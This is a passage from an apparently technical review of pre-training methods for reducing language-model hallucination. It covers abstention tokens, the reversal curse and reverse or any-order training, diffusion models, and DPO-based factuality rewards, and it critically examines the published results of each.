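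Marking a doubtful answer instead of withholding it partly avoids that drawback, because the user still sees the answer along with a warning. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) compares fine-tuning with a similar token placed before the answer, after it, or in place of it. Placing the token after the answer worked best overall, probably because the model had processed most of its answer before judging it.

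### Does it have to happen in pre-training?

Models can also learn to abstain later, during fine-tuning. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) describes fine-tuning six open models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, to abstain when their own token probabilities were low. This method was competitive with fine-tuning that used labels for right and wrong answers, though it needed none. The [IDK] loss also needs no such labels, but it requires far more text.

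The effect of [IDK] training on a model's internal vectors is also uncertain. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo report that the training made it easier to predict from these vectors whether the model's answer would be right. But with the best layer chosen for each dataset, these predictions were better for the trained Mistral than for the original on only 7 of the 16 datasets.

A model that learns to abstain early in training may lose that ability later. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made a model worse at abstaining. Cohen and colleagues describe fine-tuning as a natural next step for their models, but they did not test it.

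### Training from scratch

No published run appears to use the [IDK] loss from the start of pre-training. Cohen and colleagues left this for future work because of the cost, and because the uncertainty factor relies on a model that already predicts reasonably well. A new model gets nearly everything wrong, so the loss would move much of the target probability to [IDK] before the model could learn. A developer would probably have to introduce the loss gradually.

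The closest work that trains models from scratch changes the training text instead. *It's All Training* (2026), from the AI developer PleIAs, describes SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens of artificial questions, reasoning and answers based on about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. The team was concerned that a corpus containing only confident answers would teach a model always to answer, so it made 20% of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge. Some of these questions have an absurd premise, for example. Special symbols in the reasoning mark claims as certain or uncertain. The models trained on SYNTH go through no separate post-training.

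To test abstention, the team asked its largest model about 500 subjects from the corpus and 600 Wikipedia subjects outside it. This model has 13 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token. It abstained on 20% of the familiar subjects and 67% of the unfamiliar ones, so its abstentions do reflect what it was taught. The comparison model, OLMoE, uses about as many parameters per token but learned from web text. On the 600 subjects outside SYNTH, the results were:

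| | SYNTH model | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 67% | 7% |
| Claims the article supported, when it answered | 960 | 10,581 |
| Claims the article contradicted, when it answered | 596 | 2,459 |
| Supported share of these claims | 62% | 81% |

The SYNTH model made about a quarter as many false claims as OLMoE but less than a tenth as many true ones. OLMoE scores higher unless the penalty for a false claim is more than about five times the reward for a true one. The SYNTH model's abstentions contained another 299 claims that the articles contradicted.

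This comparison is not matched, because OLMoE trained on about 100 times as many tokens, which probably covered many of the 600 subjects. The PleIAs team trained two smaller models on web and Wikipedia text, using the same design as one of its own models, but compared only their accuracy. It also did not train a model without the 20% of questions that call for caution, so the effect of those questions is unknown.

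The certainty symbols carried some information in the larger models. When uncertain symbols outnumbered certain ones, the share of supported claims in the largest model's answers fell from 0.50 to 0.41. In the smallest model, with 56 million parameters, the share stayed at 0.17, although the model made slightly fewer claims. Removing the reasoning, including the symbols, lowered a 600-million-parameter model's TruthfulQA score from 42.6% to 33.5% but left its average factual recall almost unchanged.

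## Training on text in both directions

A model may fail to recall a fact because its training text stated the fact in the opposite order from the question. Training a model to predict text in both directions, or in any order, reduces this problem, but there is little evidence that it reduces false statements. In the most direct comparison, two base models trained to predict text in any order gave fewer correct answers than similar left-to-right models.

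### What BatGPT reported

Like Huang and colleagues, Alansari and Luqman list left-to-right reading among the causes of hallucination. They argue that a left-to-right model relies on nearby patterns and may invent content when its input is ambiguous. *Deploying AI for Signal Processing education* (Haupt, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents the model BatGPT as a remedy but gives no measurements.

BatGPT comes from two Chinese universities, and its main version has 15 billion parameters. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BatGPT*, trained it to predict each token from the tokens before it and, separately, from the tokens after it:

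$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(t_i \mid t_{<i}) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(t_i \mid t_{>i})$$

The BatGPT paper states that training on text in both directions alleviates hallucination, but it reports results only on two sets of exam questions in Chinese, neither of which measures hallucination. BatGPT scored 57.4% on one set and 36.7% on the other. On the second set, random guessing scores 25% and the much smaller ChatGLM-6B scored 37.5%. The paper also includes no comparison with a left-to-right version of the model.

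Training in both directions also doesn't quite address the complaint that left-to-right models miss later text. Each term in BatGPT's loss uses text from only one side, so the model never learns to combine the two sides. And a chatbot already has the user's whole question when it starts to answer, so it isn't missing any later text. A better argument for training in both directions is that it affects which facts a model can recall.

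### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that a model trained on "A is B" fails to answer who or what B is. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". One set of 30 facts always gave the name first, and another set of 30 always gave the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. The model then answered new questions in both directions:

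| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When tested in reverse, from description to name, the model gave the right name no more probability than a random name from the training set. It didn't help to change the model size, use a larger dataset, or add other facts in both orders as examples of the pattern. But models could easily reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, so the problem is in what they learn from training text.

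A similar gap appears with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but not Tom Cruise as her son. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and its post-training may have discouraged answers about private individuals. But the Llama-1 base models, which had no such post-training, also did worse when given the parent's name.

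The reversal curse matters most for rare facts, because a fact that appears only once in the training corpus appears in only one order. A large corpus will probably state a famous fact in both orders.

### Why the loss does not teach the reverse

Treat the director's name as one token, $N$, and the film's title as another, $T$, and ignore the words between them. If the name comes first, the next-token loss is

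$$L = -\ln p(N) - \ln p(T \mid N)$$

To answer "Who directed *A Journey Through Time*?", the model needs a high value of $p(N \mid T)$, which is not in the formula. *The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) makes this central to its explanation. In principle, the missing probability can be calculated from the others, as $p(N \mid T) = p(N)\,p(T \mid N)/p(T)$. But a model predicts each token from the text it has been given, without doing this calculation.

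The effect on training is easiest to see in a very simple model that stores a separate score $s_{c,v}$ for each token $v$ that could follow each context $c$. The gradients, which determine how training changes the scores, are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{N,v}} = p(v \mid N) - \mathbf{1}[v = T] \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{T,v}} = 0$$

where $\mathbf{1}[v = T]$ is one for the right title and zero for every other token. Training raises the score of the title after the name, but every score after the title stays the same.

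Berglund and colleagues' results suggest that learning a fact in one direction doesn't help a Transformer with the other, although in theory it could, because the model uses the same parameters for all contexts. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) reports the same failure in small Transformers with different vocabulary sizes, numbers of layers and ways of encoding position.

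A model that fails to recall a fact may either abstain or state something false. Base models rarely abstain, so better recall should reduce their errors on these questions. In an assistant that already abstains when unsure, better recall would mainly turn abstentions into right answers. Most experiments on the remedies report only accuracy, so they can't show whether a model also makes fewer false statements when it doesn't know the answer.

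### Adding reversed copies of the text

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, keep the next-token loss and train on a reversed copy of each document as well as the original. They tried several ways of reversing the text. For the sentence "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is the mother of Tom Cruise", these include:

| Method | Reversed copy |
|---|---|
| Word by word | Cruise Tom of mother the is Pfeiffer Lee Mary |
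| Names kept intact | Tom Cruise of mother the is Mary Lee Pfeiffer |
| Random segments, with markers between them | of Tom Cruise / the mother / Mary Lee Pfeiffer is |

The model reads the reversed copies from left to right, as if they were in a second language. If a sentence names a mother before her son, the original trains the model to predict the son from the mother, and the reversed copy trains it to predict the mother from the son.

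In a test on invented biographies, reversing the training text helped only when names stayed intact. Models had to give a person's full name from six details about them. Accuracy was 0% with ordinary training and with reversal by token or by word, but 99% when the reversal kept names intact. BatGPT may have the same problem as token reversal, because its right-to-left term also predicts the tokens of a name in reverse order. No method worked when the model had only the birth date. Golovneva and colleagues attribute this to the model linking the name to all the details together rather than to each one separately.

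They also pre-trained models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch. The reversed models trained on one trillion tokens of text in each direction. One baseline trained on two trillion tokens of ordinary text, which takes the same compute, and another on the same one trillion tokens in the ordinary direction only. The results on real celebrities and nine general benchmarks were:

| Training | Parent from celebrity | Celebrity from parent | Celebrity from parent, best of ten attempts | Average on general benchmarks |
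|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, equal compute | 1.6% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 49.4% |
| Ordinary, equal text | 0.4% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 47.5% |
| Reversed, some names intact | 0.8% | 3.6% | 10.4% | 47.6% |
| Reversed, random segments | 1.2% | 1.6% | 6.6% | 48.8% |

Reverse training improved recall in the harder direction, but all the scores were very low. At equal compute, it also lowered the general average and recall of parents on the first attempt, so it suits a team that is short of text better than one that is short of compute. Finding names took so much additional compute that Golovneva and colleagues kept names intact in only 5% of the reversed text and reversed the rest word by word.

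A team that knows which facts matter can wait until fine-tuning to train in both directions. When Golovneva and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on invented facts, adding copies with random segments reversed raised its recall of names from 0% to 99% and of descriptions from 4% to 70%. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), a change to the fine-tuning objective raised a Llama model's accuracy on a similar test by about 70 points. These methods help only with facts in the fine-tuning data, whereas reversed pre-training could cover facts that nobody has listed.

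### Predicting any part of a text from any other

Kitouni and colleagues change the objective instead of the text. For each training text, they pick a share $r$ at random between 0 and 1, hide that share of the tokens and train the model to predict them from the visible ones. The loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{r} \sum_{i \text{ hidden}} \ln p(t_i \mid \text{visible tokens})$$

Over many passes, the model learns to predict the title from the name, the name from the title, and either one from fragments of the sentence. Varying $r$ is important. Older models such as BERT are trained with a fixed share of tokens hidden, often 15%, so they rarely have to predict a whole long name. In Kitouni and colleagues' simplest test, hiding a fixed share gave about 20% accuracy in both directions.

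They compared this any-order objective with the next-token loss, and in two of the tests also with the next-token loss on original and token-by-token reversed text:

| Test | Next-token loss | Next-token loss, with reversed text | Any order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of codes, same order as in training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pairs of codes, opposite order | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Birth date from an invented person's name | 100% | 100% | 100% |
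| Name from the birth date | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| Wikipedia facts, same order as in the text | 14% | – | 11% |
| Wikipedia facts, opposite order | 4.3% | – | 7.9% |

Training a model on an equal mix of left-to-right and right-to-left prediction, which is very close to BatGPT's objective, gave results similar to those for reversed text. So the most relevant evidence suggests that BatGPT's training would not fix the reversal curse for answers longer than one token.

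The any-order objective is much harder to learn than next-token prediction, because it requires predicting a text from a few scattered words. The model kept improving at naming people from their birth dates long after it had perfected the other direction. On Wikipedia facts, the gain of 3.6 points in one direction came with a loss of 3 points in the other. The Wikipedia models had only 100 million parameters, so it is unclear how this trade-off would change in a large model.

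One of the experiments measured false statements and showed that training on unmarked reversed text can teach a model new ones. Many relations don't work in reverse. For example, if Alice is Bob's parent, Bob is not Alice's parent. When Kitouni and colleagues reversed the order of names in the training text without marking the reversed passages, the model wrongly concluded that such relations held in reverse in 44% of cases. It never did so with markers or with the any-order objective.

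Kitouni and colleagues suggest that the curse leads to hallucination in practice. Their example is a model that has memorised a list of footballers in which details follow each name. If a user asks for players of a certain nationality and position, the model may invent some. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

### Diffusion language models

The any-order objective is also the basis of masked diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in blanks. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used it in *Large Language Diffusion Models* to pre-train LLaDA, a Transformer with 8 billion parameters, on 2.3 trillion tokens. To answer a question, LLaDA starts with a row of blanks and predicts all of them at once. It keeps the predictions with the highest probability, blanks out the rest and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

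Pre-training LLaDA took 130,000 hours on H800 GPUs, which Nie and colleagues describe as similar to the compute needed for a left-to-right model of the same size. Generation is harder to make efficient because LLaDA can't store the keys and values for earlier tokens and reuse them at every step, as a left-to-right model can. Filling in one blank can change the vectors at every position.

To test recall in both directions, Nie and colleagues gave models a line from a famous Chinese poem and asked for the next line or the previous one:

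| | Next line | Previous line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9% | 38.0% |
| LLaDA 8B | 48.8% | 42.4% |

LLaDA's results are more balanced than Qwen's, mostly because it is much worse at giving the next line. It scored 27 points lower than Qwen on that task and 4 points higher at giving the previous line. The models also trained on different data, so the test can't show how much of either difference is due to diffusion.

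### Do diffusion models hallucinate less?

In theory, a model that sees a whole draft at once could notice a contradiction and fix it. Guo and Tan (2026), in *Lost in Diffusion*, tested whether this happens by comparing two diffusion base models with left-to-right ones. They paired LLaDA with LLaMA-3-8B, which has a similar design, and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B, whose parameters were the starting point for Dream's training. The tests were 5,000 short questions drawn from Wikipedia, 250 requests for long answers, and questions about 2,000 invented species and medicines. In this table, the error rates follow from the published shares of right answers and refusals:

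| | LLaMA-3 | LLaDA | Qwen2.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions: right answers | 10.3% | 3.9% | 9.1% | 6.0% |
| Short questions: errors | 61.0% | 74.7% | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Short questions: abstentions | 28.7% | 21.4% | 18.1% | 27.0% |
| Long answers: supported claims | 40.8% | 27.1% | 37.6% | 34.5% |
| Invented names treated as real | 73.4% | 87.1% | 94.1% | 98.5% |

Guo and Tan conclude that diffusion models hallucinate more. The evidence is clear for LLaDA but less so for Dream. They count errors as a share of attempted questions, which gives 92.5% for Dream and 89.1% for Qwen. But Dream abstained more often, so it made fewer errors across all questions. It scores higher than Qwen on the short questions if each error subtracts more than about half a point. It still did worse than Qwen on long answers and on invented names.

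Neither pair is a matched comparison. LLaMA-3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than six times as many as LLaDA, which could explain much of its lead in correct answers. Dream started with Qwen's knowledge, but its further training may have changed or erased some of it.

The results are still evidence against the idea that diffusion models correct their own mistakes. Once these models finalize a token, they can't change it, so an early error affects everything around it. Giving LLaDA eight times as many steps to write a long answer made almost no difference, though Dream improved steadily with more steps. Some errors also weren't hallucinations in the usual sense, because the output wasn't fluent. When annotators labelled 200 faulty outputs, they found leftover fragments in 60% of LLaDA's and sudden changes of subject, such as to a coding tutorial, in 58% of Dream's.

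Results for models with post-training are mixed. LLaDA2.0-mini treated 39% of the invented names as real, compared with 80% for Ling-mini-2.0, the left-to-right model it was built from. But nearly half of LLaDA2.0-mini's refusals used the same stock phrase, so it may have just learned to refuse more often. In long answers, 95% of the claims made by the assistant version of Dream were supported, but it made only 23 claims in total, compared with 13,281 for the assistant version of Qwen.

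Models that describe images also show no consistent advantage for either approach. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured how often the objects in a description were missing from the picture. The diffusion model Dream-VL had the lowest rate of the models tested, 11.7%, compared with 14.0% for the left-to-right Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Another diffusion model, Dimple, had a rate of 19.6%, substantially worse than a left-to-right model trained on the same data. Making Dimple generate text in a left-to-right style lowered its rate to 16.2% without retraining, so its errors came partly from the way it generated text. All these errors contradict a supplied image, so they provide little evidence about facts recalled from memory.

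## Rewarding factual accuracy during pre-training

Changing the order of prediction still only teaches a model to reproduce what people wrote. In 2026, two teams instead used continued pre-training to teach models to prefer the more accurate of two answers. A team at Meta raised a small model's average on a group of factuality tests to 57.6, compared with 44.0 after ordinary training, but the same judge model graded answers in both the training and most of the tests. A team at Alibaba nearly tripled a model's accuracy on PopQA, but the team used the PopQA questions as training data.

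### Preferring one answer to another

The next-token loss does not mark any statement as false. Preference training can supply statements labelled as false, which matter in Kalavasis and colleagues' theorem, but developers mostly use it in post-training.

Both teams used a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). It needs a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $w$ and a rejected answer $l$. It compares the model in training, $\pi$, with a frozen copy of the model from before this training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

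$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to a change in the probabilities. The loss falls when the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's increases relative to the same ratio under the frozen copy.

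*PretrainRL*, the Alibaba team's paper, gives the example of a model that names Rome as the capital of Arno, a department of Napoleon's empire. The right answer is Florence. With invented probabilities, each answer treated as one token and $\beta$ set to 0.1, training could lead to any of these outcomes:

| | Florence | Rome | DPO loss | Next-token loss on "Florence" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.693 | 3.912 |
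| Rome falls, all other answers grow in proportion | 0.032 | 0.04 | 0.564 | 3.442 |
| Both answers fall | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.489 | 4.605 |
| Florence rises, Rome falls | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.489 | 1.609 |

When only Rome falls, it loses 0.36 of the probability, but Florence gains just 0.012 of that. The rest goes to other wrong answers, which started with more probability. DPO loss depends only on how the two answers change relative to each other, so it is the same for the last two outcomes, even though the model has learned the right answer in one and almost lost it in the other. Adding the next-token loss on the right answer would give these outcomes different losses.

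### Judging continuations of web text

Tan, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Pretraining*, the Meta team's paper, started from a Llama 2 base model with 1.4 billion parameters and continued its pre-training on SlimPajama, a filtered public corpus. Their factuality training repeats four steps:

1. The model reads part of a document and writes 16 different continuations of 128 tokens each, or roughly 100 words.
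2. A judge model checks each continuation against the document's real next 128 tokens. It awards 1 for no hallucination, 0.5 for a possible one and 0 for a definite one.
3. The judge also compares the continuations with each other, two at a time, and picks the more coherent one. The share of comparisons that a continuation wins is its quality score.
4. The software adds the two scores. The continuation with the highest total becomes the preferred answer in DPO, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected answer.

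The judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI far larger than the model in training. It was instructed to treat the real continuation as accurate, also use its own general knowledge, and ignore style and odd but plausible events in stories.

This reward can discourage a model from inventing details. Suppose the real text gives a councillor's birthday. A continuation with a different date contradicts the text and should score 0, while one that leaves the date out can score 1, the same as one that gets it right. A model that doesn't know the date therefore does better by not giving one. But vague text can also score as well as informative text. Tan and colleagues do not report how many factual claims their models made before and after training, so some of the improvement may come from making fewer claims.

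The quality score is partly a safeguard against empty output. In one of Tan and colleagues' safety experiments, a model trained on its own continuations without a judge collapsed into meaningless strings, which scored 99.5% on safety. Such strings also contain no false claims, so a factuality score alone could reward them too. But adding the two scores has a drawback. A continuation with a definite error that wins every quality comparison (0 + 1) gets the same total as an accurate one that loses every comparison (1 + 0). DPO can therefore favour a fluent falsehood over a clumsy but accurate passage.

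The method is also weak at handling errors in the corpus. If a web page wrongly states that the Nile flows south, the judge's instruction to treat the page as correct conflicts with what it learned in training. On less familiar subjects, the page may be the judge's only source of information. The method is therefore better suited to stopping a model from adding its own errors than to removing those already in the training text.

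### What the 57.6 measures

The factuality average was 42.3 for the base model, 44.0 after ordinary continued pre-training and 57.6 with the new method. Tan and colleagues report a relative improvement of 36.2% "over standard pretraining", but that figure compares the method with the untouched base model. Compared with the model that had continued training on the same corpus, the improvement is about 31%. The individual results were:

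| Test | Base model | Ordinary training | With the reward | Who grades it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations of unseen SlimPajama text | 36.6 | 35.4 | 63.5 | GPT-OSS-120B |
| FActScore questions | 50.0 | 48.9 | 69.3 | GPT-OSS-120B |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 50.0 | 50.8 | 54.6 | GPT-OSS-120B |
| HaluEval, questions | 50.1 | 51.4 | 58.5 | GPT-OSS-120B |
| HaluEval, summaries | 50.0 | 61.5 | 84.7 | GPT-OSS-120B |
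| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 22.4 | 21.5 | 27.7 | Answer key |
| TruthfulQA, MC2 | 35.9 | 35.5 | 42.5 | Answer key |

The average of 57.6 combines different kinds of score, so it isn't the percentage of the model's statements that were true. On FActScore and HaluEval, the judge compared two answers and picked the more accurate one, which is why the base model scores about 50. The FActScore result here is therefore a win rate, not the usual percentage of correct claims. The judge was also told not to penalise an answer for being generic or leaving out details, so a model can win by making fewer claims.

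A result for a larger model casts more doubt on the average. Llama-3.1 8B scored 66.4% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, while the small base model scored 26.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Yet Llama's factuality average was only 26.3. It did well on FActScore, with 70.5, but scored between 8.3 and 14.9 on the three HaluEval tests. A lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain why it lost about nine in ten of the HaluEval comparisons. The format or length of its answers may be the reason, but Tan and colleagues do not investigate this.

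TruthfulQA provides the most independent evidence because it is scored with an answer key instead of the judge. The method beat ordinary training by 6.2 points on MC1 and 7.0 on MC2. These improvements are real but small. On MC1, the base model scored about the same as random guessing, and the trained model scored only about five points higher. TruthfulQA also provides little evidence about rare facts. If the seven improvements over ordinary training count equally, 86% of the total comes from tests that the training judge graded.

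The factuality reward had its own effect. When Tan and colleagues rewarded only quality, the factuality average was 43.6, slightly below the result of ordinary training, even though the model's writing improved greatly. General ability did not decline in the factuality run, where the average on eight standard tests was 50.5, compared with 46.8 after ordinary training. It is still uncertain how much of the effect is greater accuracy and how much is the model learning what this judge accepts.

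### How reliable the judge is

Tan and colleagues compared possible judges on 200 passages. They judged GPT-4o the best from their own reading, so they used its labels as the standard. When GPT-OSS-120B could see the real continuation, it agreed with these labels 73% of the time on average across five versions of the instructions, with a range from 57% to 95%.

The wording of the instructions greatly changed the labels. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, found definite hallucinations in 93% of the model-written continuations under the strictest version, 43% under the most lenient, and 55% under the second most lenient, which was the one used for training. The judge also raised many apparent false alarms when it had nothing to compare a passage with. Under similar instructions, it found definite hallucinations in 21% of the original, mostly human-written passages, while GPT-4o found them in 2%. In training,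 the judge always had the real text, so it should have made fewer of these mistakes.

Random mistakes in the labels slow training down, but consistent ones are more harmful. If the judge tends to miss wrong dates, for instance, DPO won't train the model to avoid them, and an evaluation that uses the same judge won't reveal the problem. Tan and colleagues tested other judges when choosing one, but their main factuality results rely on GPT-OSS-120B.

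The judge has 120 billion parameters, so it may be passing on some of its own knowledge through its choices. Tan and colleagues present the Llama-3.1 8B results as evidence that their gains don't come simply from such a transfer. But that model wasn't the judge in the factuality experiment, so its scores can't rule out this explanation for the factuality gains. A developer who already has a strong model might welcome the transfer. But if the method works by copying from a better model, a team training the most capable model of its time may not have one to copy from.

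### Only continued pre-training was tested

Tan and colleagues tested factuality only in continued pre-training, although they describe their approach as building more factual models "from the ground up". Their experiments with training from scratch were on safety. A model with random parameters writes gibberish, so comparing its continuations with each other would teach it little at first. The judge in the from-scratch experiments could therefore also choose the original text or a rewritten version of it. As the model improved, the judge chose the model's own continuations more often.

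The best of these runs raised the safety average from 85.2 to 97.5. It also won 32.4% of quality comparisons against the existing Llama base model, compared with 1.3% for ordinary training of the same length. These results suggest that a judge can be useful early in training, at least for small models and short runs. Safety is an easier target than factuality, though, because a judge can detect abuse from the text alone but needs world knowledge or a reference to detect a wrong date.

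They also did not test whether the factuality gain lasts through post-training. If it does not, the argument for making accuracy part of pre-training is weaker, because a developer could apply much the same reward later.

### Turning fact triples into preferences

*PretrainRL*, from the Alibaba team, needs no judge because it starts from facts with known answers. Each training example comes from a fact triple, such as a film, the relation "director" and the director's name. The subject and relation become a question, and the object is the preferred answer. Each question also needs a plausible wrong answer as the rejected one.

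It finds one with beam search, which generates text by extending several partial answers at once and keeping the most probable ones at each step. This yields a ranked list of complete answers. The team collects these answers for each type of question, such as "Who was the director of…?", and keeps the 20 that the model produces most often. For each training question, it picks five of the 20 at random and pairs each with the right answer. A director whom the model names too readily would therefore become a rejected answer for many films that someone else directed.

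When the wrong answers came from the most popular tenth of answers in the dataset, regardless of what the model tended to say, Qwen3-4B reached only 24.75% on PopQA, below the 29.97% it reached by training on the right answers alone. Wrong answers from the model's own output raised it to 37.69%. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, so poorly chosen wrong answers appear to be worse than none.

The full loss adds the next-token loss on the question and its right answer to the DPO loss:

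$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda L_{\text{next-token}}$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The *PretrainRL* team added it because DPO, when the right answer starts with a very low probability, tends to lower the falsehood further instead of raising the truth. They tested each part separately on existing base models:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3-8B | Qwen3-4B, right answer in the top 50 |
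|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 13.05% | 16.32% | 23.66% | 31.60% |
| DPO alone | 9.67% | 13.08% | 15.68% | 18.06% |
| Next-token loss alone | 29.97% | 38.53% | 13.40% | 60.36% |
| Both | 37.69% | 48.61% | 50.16% | 66.39% |

The first three columns give accuracy on PopQA, which DPO alone lowered for every model. The last column helps explain the drop. After DPO alone, the right answer was missing from Qwen3-4B's 50 most probable answers much more often. This fits the outcome in the Arno example where both answers lose probability. However, DPO alone raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 20.65% to 33.84% on a second dataset of questions about places, industries, materials and similar properties.

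The next-token training baseline for Llama3-8B looks wrong, because training on the right answers lowered the model's accuracy on the same questions from 23.66% to 13.40%. Every method used the same training settings, which may have suited some of them badly. Llama's large gain from adding DPO to next-token training is therefore weak evidence for DPO. The two Qwen models' gains of 7.7 and 10.1 points over next-token training are more believable.

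### A test of memorisation

The main problem is that the models were tested on the same questions they were trained on. The team trained them on about 13,000 PopQA questions, repeated three times, then tested them on PopQA, and describes no held-out questions. The results therefore show how well a model memorises a list of answers, but can't show that it hallucinates less on other facts.

The rise from 13.05% to 37.69% is less impressive because Qwen3-4B had seen every question with its answer three times and still failed on 62% of them. Hron and colleagues found that a model trained from scratch needed more than 20 passes to recall its facts reliably, so three may be too few. *PretrainRL* also compares these models with closed commercial models, which is unfair because the commercial models didn't train on the answers in the same way.

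Memorisation can still be useful. A company may want a model that recalls exactly the products in its catalogue, and the comparison between methods is informative for that narrower aim. But training a model to answer 13,000 questions more confidently could also make it more confident on unfamiliar questions. The average probability that Qwen3-4B gave to right answers, when they were among its top 50, rose from 12.38% to 31.42%. The team doesn't report how the probability of wrong answers changed.

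Tests of general ability gave mixed results. Qwen3-4B's score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 71.80 to 66.07. Its score on school-level arithmetic problems fell from 83.62 to 80.97, while its score on a harder mathematics test rose from 14.46 to 17.22 and its scores on two broad knowledge tests fell slightly. *PretrainRL* reports no noticeable decline, but a loss of almost six points on BBH is noticeable. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the scores much further, to 4.02 on BBH and 0.53 on the arithmetic problems. Such low scores suggest that the fine-tuned model could no longer write out a solution, perhaps because it had learned to give very short answers. The comparison doesn't include ordinary continued training, so it can't show whether the DPO term protected general ability.

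The team's results also weaken its case for acting before post-training. The team argues that knowledge in a post-trained model is more "rigid", and tested this by applying the same method to the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B. That model's accuracy on PopQA rose by 22.5 points, from 10.70% to 33.21%, while the base model's rose by 24.6. On the second dataset, the gains were 23.5 and 25.6 points respectively. The base model improved more, but the method still provided most of the benefit when applied after post-training.

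### Do frequent facts crowd out rare ones?

*PretrainRL* lowers the probability of falsehoods on the grounds that frequent facts crowd out rare ones. Suppose a corpus contains "Brand A shoes are red" 1,000 times and "Brand B shoes are blue" once. The paper argues that a model may learn to follow "shoes are" with "red" whatever the brand. It would then be learning which objects usually go with a relation and ignoring the subject.

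The next-token loss does not favour this shortcut if a model has enough capacity to learn both facts. The best a model can do without using the brand is to give "red" a probability of 1000/1001 and "blue" 1/1001. Its total loss on the colours is then

$$-1000 \ln \frac{1000}{1001} - \ln \frac{1}{1001} = 1.00 + 6.91 = 7.91$$

A model that uses the brand can reduce this to nearly zero without giving up one fact to learn the other. *PretrainRL* makes the shortcut of always answering "red" look more attractive than it is, because its formula weights probabilities by frequency, while the real loss uses their logarithms. The shortcut scores within a thousandth of the best possible under the paper's formula, but the real loss penalizes a model infinitely if it is certain of "red" and "blue" appears.

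Still, the benefit of learning the rare fact is small. A loss of 7.91 averaged over 1,001 sentences is less than 0.008 per sentence, and a model with limited capacity can often lower its loss more by learning something else. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports results that fit this explanation, from an experiment that mixed a fact-dense dataset into a much larger amount of web text. Models recalled none of the dataset's facts until it made up a large enough share of the mix, and model size had a similar threshold. This crowding out comes from competition for capacity and training time, so it can happen even when the competing text doesn't resemble the rare fact.

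Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, found that larger models confuse frequent and rare facts more than smaller ones do, which is evidence that capacity isn't the whole explanation. They trained models from scratch on artificial sequences in which one pattern was between 2 and 100 times as common as a similar one. In their illustration, a model that has seen "Happy New Year" much more often than "Happy Groundhog Day" might finish "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". They divided the rate at which a model gave the common ending after the rare beginning by the rate at which it correctly gave that ending after the common beginning.

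This rate rose linearly with the logarithm of the frequency ratio, so going from 2:1 to 20:1 would add as much as going from 5:1 to 50:1. It also rose with model size, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their training data more efficiently and so absorb rare patterns into common ones. The result is limited evidence about facts in real text, because the sequences consisted of randomly chosen tokens. The larger models also came from different families from the smaller ones, and the measure counts only errors that repeat the common ending, not all errors. On PopQA, larger base models did better. The three sizes of Qwen3 scored 13.05%, 16.32% and 19.41% before any extra training.

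A common wrong answer alone doesn't prove that a frequent fact displaced a rare one. A model that never learned the colour of Brand B shoes will also output "red", because that is the best guess without further information. Zucchet and colleagues' models did the same early in training, when they had learned how common each birthplace was but not who came from where. To separate the two explanations, researchers could vary the number of mentions of Brand A while keeping the number of mentions of Brand B and the total amount of training on other text fixed. If recall of Brand B falls as mentions of Brand A increase, the frequent fact is displacing the rare one.

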